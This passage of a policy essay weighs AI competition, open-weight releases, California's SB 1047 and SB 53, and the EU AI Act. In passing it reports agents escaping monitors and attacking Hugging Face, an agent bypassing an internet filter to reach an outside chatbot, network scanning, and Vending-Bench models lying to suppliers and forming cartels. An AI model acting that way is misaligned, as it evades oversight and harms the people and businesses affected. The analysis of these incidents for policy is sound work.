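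They also leave it unclear whether the market would reward dishonest models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports no deception or power-seeking by Claude Opus 4.8, which also formed fewer cartels than earlier models but earned much less. If customers choose agents by how much they earn, a developer could lose sales by making its model more honest. But Opus 4.8 did badly partly because it fell for scams, and an honest agent need not be gullible. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics against a rival that lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman had an obvious interest in saying so, but if he is right, a model can succeed without being dishonest.

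TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that a simulation doesn't prove how a model would behave in a live business. A model that recognises it is playing a game may treat lying as part of the game, as poker players do. A real company would also be liable under competition law if its agent formed a cartel. But the instruction to make money is realistic. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month in 2025, and its instructions, reproduced in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), included "Your task is to generate profits". Any shopkeeper might give an employee the same instruction and assume the employee knew not to fix prices.

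### What companies changed under pressure

AI companies have written the possibility of a race into their own safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company watches for dangerous capabilities and protects against them. When it announced the new version, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

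According to Fortune (2025), the clause attracted criticism. The conditions would make a sudden, secret relaxation harder to justify, but if every company promised only to stay a little safer than the least careful one, that company would set the standard for the whole industry. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether it had met the conditions. The clause is good evidence that OpenAI expected competitive pressure, but on its own it is no evidence that the company gave in to it.

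Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the old policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new one, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The rewrite also introduced published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

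This condition closely resembles the result of the race model, in which a team can take only as much care as its lead allows. A serious argument for the condition is that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones will build the most capable AI. But every developer that considers itself the careful one can use this argument. It also doesn't depend on profit, since a charity that distrusted its rivals could give the same reason for continuing.

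Changes of ownership may add to the pressure. OpenAI, then a non-profit, capped investors' returns when it set up a for-profit arm in 2019. The structure it adopted in October 2025 has no cap, although a non-profit foundation still appoints the company's board. OpenAI and Anthropic are both heading for stock market listings, according to an August 2026 report in The Business Times. A listed company that pauses its work can expect its share price to fall that day, and its managers are often paid partly in shares. But listed companies also have to tell investors about serious risks to their business, so outsiders might learn more about AI companies' failures than they do now.

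### The pauses of 2026

Competition still left companies some room for caution in 2026, when two of the leading developers stopped some of their training. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by reward) meant for its products. It also kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. In a post that month, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. It did this six months after dropping its pledge to pause, so a company can be more cautious than its written commitments require.

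OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

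These decisions are the best evidence against a strong form of the causal version. OpenAI gave up time and probably money without any assurance that its rivals would wait. Google announced a new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September.

But the pauses followed incidents, while the companies faced intense public attention. They show that embarrassment and the threat of regulation can outweigh the wish to stay ahead, at least for some weeks. OpenAI had not stopped for long after earlier warnings, and it began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after ending the August hold. And pausing after an accident helps only if the accident is small enough to recover from. In the race model, the first disaster is final, which is what people who fear loss of control have in mind.

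There is still no clear case in which commercial pressure led to an AI's escape. The Hugging Face attack comes closest. OpenAI left its monitors off and its agents escaped, but there is no public evidence that a product deadline or a rival's progress was the reason. If investigators found a message from a manager refusing to delay the tests because of a competitor, the evidence that competition contributed to the escape would be much stronger.

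### Would a public project be safer?

A laboratory run by a government or a charity would have no shareholders. It could ignore users' ratings, and it wouldn't need people to use its chatbot every day. This would remove one source of misalignment, but the laboratory would still have to train its models towards something it could measure. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had learned to be persistent at difficult technical tasks, and a military laboratory would want that persistence too.

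Governments can also take fatal risks without a profit motive. The Soviet state owned the Chernobyl reactor that exploded in 1986. The reactor's designers had known for about three years that its control rods could briefly increase the reaction they were meant to stop, but they hadn't fixed the fault. Secrecy and production targets led to the kind of neglect that critics of AI companies blame on the market. A government that ran its own AI project would also be supervising itself, whereas a company is at least subject to outside regulators and courts.

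OpenAI began as a non-profit and turned to investors largely because advanced AI needs so much computing power. A non-profit that refuses such money may keep its principles but fall behind, and in the race model a losing team's precautions make no difference. The non-profit could still help by publishing safety methods for others to use, a possibility the model leaves out.

A public project would end the race if it had no competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with no rivals has no reason to choose less than complete safety. A national project would still have competitors in other countries, and its enmity towards them might be greater than Google's towards OpenAI. Only an international project, or an agreement to slow down together, would remove that pressure. But an international project would give one organisation sole access to the most capable AI, which is one of the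 conditions that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn could make a coup possible.

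## Would wider access to AI models curb corporate power, and at what risk?

Giving everybody a copy of the most capable AI would stop any single organisation from having sole access to it. Some developers already publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the models. Non-profits such as the Linux Foundation support this. More surprisingly, Google, Microsoft and Amazon do too.

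### What the download leaves out

A company that sells access to a closed model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can monitor how customers use it, change its behaviour or withdraw it. A company that releases a model's weights gives up these powers, because it can't see what people do with their copies or take them back. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) explains that people can run these open models on their own computers without sending anyone their data, and can retrain them for purposes the developer never considered.

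Releasing a model's weights falls well short of making it open source. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, a standards body for open software, released a definition of open-source AI (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025). It requires developers to provide the model's weights, its code and information about its training data, and to let people use, study, change and share the system for any purpose. According to Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, most open-weight releases leave out the full training code and the required details about the data. Users can modify these models but can't trace where the training data came from.

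Critics of AI companies need some information that a model's weights don't contain. Researchers can test a downloaded model for racial bias, but they have to compare the model with its training data to learn how the bias got there. They also can't learn from the weights who labelled that data or what the company paid the labellers.

### Independence, scrutiny and defence

The best argument for open weights is that they protect customers from the seller. ChatGPT's users got the flattering version of GPT-4o whether they wanted it or not. A hospital with its own copy of an open model can keep the version it has tested indefinitely, but it must repair any faults itself. Kapoor and colleagues add that the developer of a closed model decides alone what behaviour is acceptable. One edit to a closed model such as Grok can change the answers everybody gets, whereas nobody could make such an edit to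 thousands of separate copies of an open model.

Open models are often cheaper too. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on hacking tasks. On tasks that both could solve reliably, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices, while the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

Wider access also helps outside researchers. Companies regularly retire closed models, which makes it impossible to repeat old experiments on them, and some research on how a model works requires its weights.

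Hugging Face found another use for open weights in July 2026, while investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents. It first gave its records of the intrusion to leading commercial models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face complained in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that these guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. It ran the model on its own machines, so none of the credentials in the records left the company. Fortune (2026) reports that this choice of model got even more attention than the attack.

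A company with a closed model could solve part of this problem by approving security teams in advance. But Hugging Face would still have had to hand sensitive records to an outside firm, and OpenAI itself was an obvious candidate.

### The same chips, clouds and data

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West doubt that open models do much to reduce corporate power. In a 2024 article in Nature, they accept that openness can make AI more transparent and let people reuse and extend it. But building and running large-scale AI still takes data, labour, software tools and computing power that a few companies control. They also warn that companies use talk of openness to influence regulation. *Democratizing AI* (2024) lists similar obstacles, including exclusive training data and the high cost of switching from one cloud provider to another.

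Evidence on market power suggests that open weights increase competition among AI models, where companies have the least power, but not among the owners of data centres.

Some of the biggest companies also support open weights. On 24 July 2026, three days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, 25 companies and organisations published a letter in favour of them. The original signatories, listed in NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, include Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face itself. Amazon, Google and OpenAI signed later, and by 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, according to the version on Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) page. The signatories argue that competition from open models keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands".

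The signatories ask the American government for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, investment in shared datasets and testing tools, and no premature restrictions on open models. None of these requests would reduce the signatories' own share of chips or cloud computing. Signing doesn't oblige a company to release an open model, and Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Google and OpenAI offer mostly closed ones. Anthropic, which also sells closed models, didn't sign.

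Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says that Microsoft shepherded the letter, which he sees as an attempt to stop the government from limiting open models on safety grounds. Widder, Whittaker and West could have predicted Microsoft's involvement, because cheap models may increase a cloud company's sales.

But the companies' self-interest doesn't make the letter wrong. Two days earlier, more than 200 start-ups had warned the government that restricting access to foreign models could create a monopoly among the AI giants, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. Few start-ups own a cloud business that would profit from open models. Nvidia's interests are also less clear than they look, because DeepSeek's cheap model caused its shares to fall sharply in January 2025.

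Nvidia has since become more powerful in open AI. On 3 September 2026 it confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, where developers share open models, for $12.93 billion, and promised to leave the site open (The Next Web, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*, 2026). Nvidia couldn't recall models already downloaded, and developers could move to another site. But it could learn before its rivals which models were gaining users, or give more prominence to those that ran best on its chips. There is no evidence that it plans to do either. Still, the purchase shows that models can be free to download while one company owns both the site where people get them and the leading brand of chips they run on.

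Any power that AI companies lose through wider access won't necessarily go to the public. Truthout argues that large companies and government agencies have the data centres, private records and specialists to make the most of open-weight models, and could use them for surveillance. An AI company can refuse to serve a police force that wants to identify protesters, but it can't stop police who have downloaded the model from running it themselves.

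### No way to recall a model

AISI warns that a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses any safeguard that depends on monitoring or banning users. Safeguards built into the model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, remain after release, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. AISI's testers didn't need to undo it when DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, because they could get around the refusals by asking again a few times.

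Open weights would also make a failure like OpenAI's much harder to contain. When OpenAI shut down the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, it at first missed a copy, even though the weights were closed. If the weights had been public, nobody could have found every copy.

The letter's signatories admit that developers can't control model weights once they are released, but argue that closed models can also be stolen, misused or faulty in ways that outsiders can't see, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. This is a good argument against relying only on closed models, and Hugging Face's experience supports it. But it assumes that defenders gain at least as much as attackers. A bank can use an open model to find holes in its software before a thief does, but the thief needs only one that the bank hasn't fixed. The assumption is weaker still for biological weapons,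 because vaccinating a population takes longer than patching software.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic shares this worry but says he would not support a ban. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that Amodei wants the government to test every model above a certain capability level before release, whether open or closed. For an open model, the test would need to cover a version with the safeguards removed, since somebody will probably make one.

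### What would an attacker gain?

Kapoor and colleagues propose judging open models by their marginal risk, which is how much they increase the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method. Suppose a developer is about to release a new model, and people worry that criminals will use it to hold a hospital's records to ransom.

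1. Specify the threat. For example, the attackers might be a small gang with modest technical skills.
2. Work out the existing risk. The gang could already buy hacking tools, use an older open model or try to trick a closed one.
3. Examine existing defences, such as the hospital's backups and software updates.
4. Find evidence of what the new model adds. AISI's tests offer some. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete.
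5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition. The hospital could use the same model to look for flaws, if it had the staff to fix them.
6. State the uncertainties. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so the model might do worse against a real hospital.

In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse and found that most studies hadn't clearly measured marginal risk. They thought this risk was low in some cases, such as using AI to find software flaws, because society had experience with similar tools. Several of the paper's many co-authors worked for companies that release or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, although they wrote in a personal capacity. Measuring marginal risk is fair to both sides, because opponents of open models can't blame them for attacks that were already easy, and supporters have to update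 their answer when models improve. The finding on software flaws needs updating after the attack on Hugging Face.

The test has two weaknesses. It covers only deliberate misuse, so it is little help in judging an open model that causes damage nobody intended. It also compares each release with whatever is already available, including earlier open models. If each new model let attackers do 10% more than the last, no single release would look alarming, but after ten releases attackers could do about two and a half times as much.

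The same comparison weakens the case for restricting American developers alone. If a Chinese company has already released an equally capable model, releasing an American one adds very little risk.

### How soon could September's capabilities be open?

Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many tests. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 in April 2026, and Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November. AISI puts the gap in hacking skills at four to seven months. On short tasks, it compared GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with Claude models released four months earlier, and on simulated networks, with Claude models released seven months earlier.

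GPT-6 Astra, which is rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, began to reach customers on 3 September 2026. If open models stayed four to seven months behind, one would match Astra between early January and early April 2027. If they trailed by six to ten months, as AISI measured for most of 2025, that would happen between March and July.

These dates are rough, partly because the lag measures how long ago closed models reached the open models' current level, not how long open models will take to reach the level of today's best closed models. Epoch AI puts the average gap at 8 points on its index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. To gain 8 points in four months, open models would have to improve about twice as fast as OpenAI's did.

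The lag also depends on what people measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trail by about seven months in a test of reasoning about photos of flat-pack furniture. AISI found a narrower gap in hacking than in 2025, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the general gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

Sudden jumps are especially hard to predict. AISI says its results don't show whether open models will match the big advances in hacking made by Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. By the same calculation, they would do so between August and November. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, Moonshot's next model, beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American evaluation but was still far behind the leading American models. It also helped with attacks without refusing. Moonshot had planned to publish K3's weights at the end of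 July, slightly too early to settle whether open models would catch up on that schedule.

Finally, wider access depends on developers choosing to release their models' weights. Meta released the weights of its Llama models but not those of Muse Spark, its leading model of April 2026. The strongest open models in these comparisons come from Chinese companies, which could also stop releasing weights, and the Trump administration was reported in July to be considering a ban on the best Chinese models. Such a ban might keep American businesses from using them, but it wouldn't remove copies that criminals had already downloaded.

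The lag also understates how far ahead a company may be, since it counts from a model's release and developers use their models internally before then. Open weights would therefore give limited protection against a coup by executives with sole access to the most capable AI, because a lead of several months might be long enough to carry one out.

### Other ways to spread power

Governments could weaken the companies without letting everyone download the most capable models. The entries in this table are rough judgements.

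| Measure | Power of AI companies | Misuse by outsiders | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Lower for sellers of models, little change for owners of chips and clouds | Higher | Harder to contain, though outsiders can study the model |
| Public computing | Lower if the state owns the machines | Little change if it checks users | Lower if it pays for safety research, higher if it adds a competitor |
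| Public ownership | Lower, but the state gains power | Little change | Depends on who supervises the state |
| Antitrust | Lower, especially in cloud computing | Little change | Higher if more rivals race |
| Access for vetted researchers | Slightly lower | Slightly higher if secrets leak | Lower |

Public computing means data centres that universities, small companies and public bodies can use without depending on a technology company. A government that buys researchers time on Amazon's cloud is still paying one of the companies it wants them to be independent of. If it buys its own machines, it has to pay a chipmaker, probably Nvidia, but not a cloud company. It would still struggle to keep up with the technology companies. A $10 billion programme would match about five days of the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan for 2026. That could pay for a great deal of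 testing, but probably not for a lasting rival to the best models. It could also pay the people who maintain open software. The AI Now Institute notes that critical infrastructure often relies on their unpaid work.

Public ownership of an AI company could mean a share of its profits, as with Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed public fund, or control of the company. A share of the profits would spread money more than power, and might make a government reluctant to restrain a company whose growth funded public services such as schools. Control would give the most capable AI to a government that already commands the army, which would make it easier for a president to stage a coup, even if it made it harder for a company executive to do so.

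Antitrust law comes closest to addressing the problem Widder, Whittaker and West describe, because a court could separate a cloud business from the AI developers it invests in. But it is slow. The ruling on Google's search monopoly came nearly four years after the government sued, while open models may need only months to catch up with closed ones. Breaking up companies could also make the race to develop AI more dangerous by narrowing the leader's advantage, as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model implies. Separating cloud businesses from developers would avoid that problem if the number of developers stayed the same.

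Giving vetted researchers access to closed models would allow much of the scrutiny that open weights provide without giving the models to criminals. It wouldn't lower what customers pay for AI. It also works badly when the company chooses the researchers and the questions, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. A legal right of access would help, and regulators could extend it to security teams like Hugging Face's.

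A developer could also give researchers and defenders a few months with a model, and publish the weights only after they had looked for dangers and fixed what they could. Customers would lose little by waiting. But if the researchers found a danger that preparation couldn't address, somebody would need the authority to forbid the release. California legislators faced a similar problem in 2024 with SB 1047, which many open-source developers feared would make them answerable for copies they no longer controlled.

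## Who stood with whom over California's SB 1047?

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. People who feared AI disasters sponsored the bill together with opponents of monopolies, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The bill is therefore a good test of the claim that companies use talk of catastrophe to get the rules they want.

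### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million of computing power. The calculation threshold was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model at the time, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). A company that spent more than $10 million retraining a covered model could also count as the developer of a new covered model.

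Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety plan. The plan had to describe the developer's tests and the conditions for a shutdown. The developer had to publish the plan, without trade secrets or dangerous details, and follow it.

The bill also banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties or $500 million of damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by an AI acting with little human supervision in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

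From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, who could have sued them for breaking the rules. If a violation hurt people, damaged property or put the public in imminent danger, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's computing power, or 30% for a repeat offence. Courts could also have awarded damages. The bill would have barred developers from using contracts to pass their liability on to customers and from punishing employees who told the state about serious risks.

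The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests how these rules might have worked. Reportable incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", provided this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff caught agents scanning the company's network. If that counted, OpenAI would have had to tell the attorney general by 30 June, eleven days before agents got into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI could have argued that scanning a network is far from causing mass casualties. The ban on risky models wouldn't have helped, because it exempted training and reasonable evaluation, and the agents were being evaluated.

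Most of these provisions were meant to address the fear of catastrophe. The rules on liability and whistleblowers also addressed the fear of corporate power, because they made it harder for a company to silence its staff or shift liability onto its customers. The only provision unrelated to catastrophe was CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups that couldn't afford to compete with the technology companies.

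One safety rule might even have strengthened the cloud companies a little, because it would have required them to find out whether their biggest customers, some of which were competitors, planned to train a covered model.

### Two wish lists in one bill

The bill had three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund belongs to the organisation behind the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. Encode Justice began in 2020 as a student campaign against using algorithms to decide who should be released before trial. Economic Security California Action is an affiliate of Economic Security Project Action, a progressive anti-monopoly group. Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, writes on his blog Astral Codex Ten that CalCompute was Economic Security California Action's idea, and that somebody apparently made "some kind of deal" to combine its wish list with the safety campaigners'.

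When the bill first passed the Senate, in May 2024, Economic Security California Action (2024) hoped that it would make AI serve the public and not just "a few powerful tech companies". That version dealt with market power much more directly than the final text. It would have required cloud companies and developers of covered models to publish uniform prices, and barred them from unlawful discrimination in setting those prices. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) quotes the group's argument that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled both cloud computing and large models, and could offer better terms to firms in which they had a stake. The pricing rule was still in the bill in June but is not in the final text.

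CalCompute survived in the final bill only as a plan. The bill created a group of 14 people to design it, but only if the legislature funded the work in the budget. The Future of Life Institute supported the bill but had warned that private donations to CalCompute would probably come from the companies the bill regulated, and could lead to regulatory capture. Gebru and her colleagues had accused the institute in 2023 of ignoring the concentration of power. Legislators only partly followed the institute's advice, and let the University of California accept private donations if it ran the cluster.

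The Senate committee's list from April 2024 names 41 supporters, most of them AI safety groups and small technology firms. The only union on it is the Iron Workers. Other supporters joined later, including the performers' union SAG-AFTRA and two women's groups, the National Organization for Women and Fund Her, which wrote to Newsom in support.

Neither the AI Now Institute nor the DAIR Institute is on the April list as a supporter or an opponent. Their absence doesn't show what either thought of the bill that passed in August. The bill might not have excited them, because its safety duties concerned only enormous harms and it didn't require companies to disclose their training data. It would, however, have made developers answer for what their models did, as the DAIR Institute statement had demanded.

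### Why the companies objected

Nine business associations opposed the bill in April. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the federal government was already dealing with AI safety. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that the bill made developers engage in "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". The exclusive version of the corporate-power argument also starts from the premise that these threats are imaginary, but here the industry used it to avoid regulation.

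Chamber of Progress also claimed to be defending competition. It said the bill treated products built on existing models more leniently than new models, which would protect the biggest developers. This is partly right, since a start-up could avoid most of the bill's requirements by building on OpenAI's model instead of training a rival. But the bill put its heaviest duties on companies with $100 million to spend on training, and few start-ups have that much.

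SiliconANGLE (2024) reported in August that Meta and Google were among the bill's opponents. According to the law firm Linklaters, OpenAI argued that the bill would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California". Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, two prominent investors in start-ups, also campaigned against it. So did Ro Khanna, the congressman who worries about AI and wages, which shows that people who distrusted technology billionaires didn't necessarily support the bill.

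Open-source developers separately complained that an early draft seemed to require them to be able to shut down copies of a model that other people were running. The Assembly committee fixed this in June by limiting the duty to copies under the developer's control. Meta's Llama 3 had 20 million downloads within four months of its release, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). Even if the bill had covered Llama 3, the amended rule wouldn't have required Meta to be able to switch off copies on other people's machines.

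A harder problem remained. Before releasing a covered model, a developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor certain modified versions of it would cause critical harm. But retraining a model is very cheap. The committee calculated that OpenAI's models begin to change their behaviour after about 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of extra training. GPT-4 reportedly learned from 13 trillion, or 65 million times as many. So if tests found that a model could help someone build a weapon, its developer could hardly rely on training it to refuse, and might have had to keep the weights private. Open-source developers were right to fear this for the most dangerous models, but not for ordinary ones. (Read literally, the final definition of modified versions left out copies that somebody had retrained for less than $10 million. This may have been a drafting mistake.)

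Anthropic changed its position. In a letter of 23 July it signalled that it could support the bill if it were amended to rely less on enforcing safety rules in advance and more on punishing developers whose carelessness led to a disaster. Legislators later dropped plans for a new regulatory division, and asked developers for "reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably "outweigh its costs", though parts remained "concerning or ambiguous to us", as quoted in West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

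A company asked for a weaker bill and got one, which a critic could call regulatory capture. But not every change helped the companies. The June version set the first compulsory audits for 2028, and the final bill moved them up to 2026.

The opposition is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies spread fear of rogue AI in order to be regulated. In May 2023, Sam Altman signed the extinction statement and told senators that safety testing was "vital". Fifteen months later, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have made such testing compulsory. The evidence better fits a narrower claim about regulatory capture, that companies welcome safety rules as long as they can choose them.

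### Was size the wrong test?

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill judged models by their cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

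Critics of the companies had made similar points. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in March 2024 that safety isn't a property of a model, because the same output can be harmless or dangerous depending on how people use it. The AI Now Institute's example of the rejected job applicant also concerns how an employer uses software, and the program at fault might be tiny.

But the two tests suit different dangers. Judging AI by its use makes sense for hiring, policing or warehouse work, where the harm comes from a deployer's decision, but it works badly for loss of control, which can happen before anybody deploys the model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, not making decisions about anyone's job or handling sensitive data on OpenAI's instructions, and they were dangerous because they were so capable. Computing power is only a rough guide to capability, but a developer knows it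 before training starts, when nobody can yet measure what the model can do.

Newsom had a stronger argument about small models. Training gets cheaper, so a dangerous model might eventually fall below the bill's $100 million cost threshold. The bill would have let officials change the computing threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have lowered the cost threshold.

Newsom may have believed his argument, or he may have used it to justify a decision that companies wanted. Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) blamed the veto on the "deep pocketed tech industry". GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill* reports that Wiener called the veto a setback for "oversight of massive corporations". By then, he was defending a bill about catastrophe as a check on corporate power.

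Some evidence suggests that Newsom meant what he wrote. He had signed over a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days. One of them, AB 2013, requires developers to publish information about their training data, as Gebru and her colleagues had asked.

Other evidence points to the industry. The coalition led by CalChamber had written in April that smaller models "can present much greater risks" than large ones and that the bill was both too broad and too narrow. Newsom's message makes the same case. He could have reached it independently, but he had certainly had the chance to hear it from the companies. He also chose Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly criticised the bill and had her own AI start-up, to help lead a study of what to do next. (Li had complained that industry's pursuit of profit was leaving public research behind, which is an argument for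 CalCompute.)

Newsom's later decisions are more revealing. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which also uses computing power to set its scope and adds a second test of size by reserving its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Two weeks later he vetoed SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. SB 7 addressed critical decisions in a high-risk setting, which he had said SB 1047 neglected.

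The simplest explanation is that Newsom cared more about what SB 1047 required of companies than about how it chose which models to cover, though he might have changed his mind about size after reading his experts' report, and he had other objections to SB 7. That doesn't prove lobbying decided the matter. Newsom boasted in his message that California has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and a governor might want to protect such an industry without being asked.

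### What survived in later laws

Wiener also wrote SB 53. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 1047, sponsored the new bill too, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
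| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| CalCompute | Planning group | Planning group |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No |
| Ban on unreasonably dangerous releases | Yes | No |
| Checks on cloud customers | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing costs, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

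An Assembly committee added the audits in July 2025 despite the industry's objections, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). By September, legislators had removed them to address opposition concerns, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators had also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the law's definitions.

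SB 53 also defines incidents more narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so OpenAI wouldn't have had to report the attack on Hugging Face as a loss of control.

Economic Security California Action celebrated CalCompute as "a public option for computing power". That description is generous for now, because the law only sets up a group to plan the cluster. The campaigners against monopoly therefore gained little from two years of work. The safety campaigners gained more, since developers must now publish a safety plan and can be fined for ignoring it.

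New York's RAISE Act lost much the same provisions. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The final act kept the duty to report incidents within 72 hours and added a state office to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president was helping to fund the campaign against Alex Bores, the act's co-sponsor.

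Two more California bills deal with who checks AI companies. AB 1405 would have AI auditors register with the state. The original version of SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers' safety practices, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. OpenAI and Anthropic backed both bills in 2026.

Their support doesn't make the bills bad, and certification could catch dangers that a company misses. But a weak inspection wouldn't justify giving a company legal protection. The Future of Life Institute argued in 2024 that technology companies "should not be grading their own homework", yet even SB 1047 let each developer hire its own auditor. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage investments, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. An AI auditor whose income depended on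 a few large developers would have a similar reason to be lenient, unless the state chose the auditor or paid for the audit.

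## How did the two camps shape the EU AI Act?

The European Union's AI Act has separate parts for harmful uses of AI and for powerful models. One part sets duties for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, judging whether people can repay a loan, and policing. It addresses the concern that institutions use AI to gain power over people, and it covers crude programs as well as advanced ones. The other part sets duties for companies that develop general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, regardless of what customers do with them. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047.

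### How general-purpose models came in

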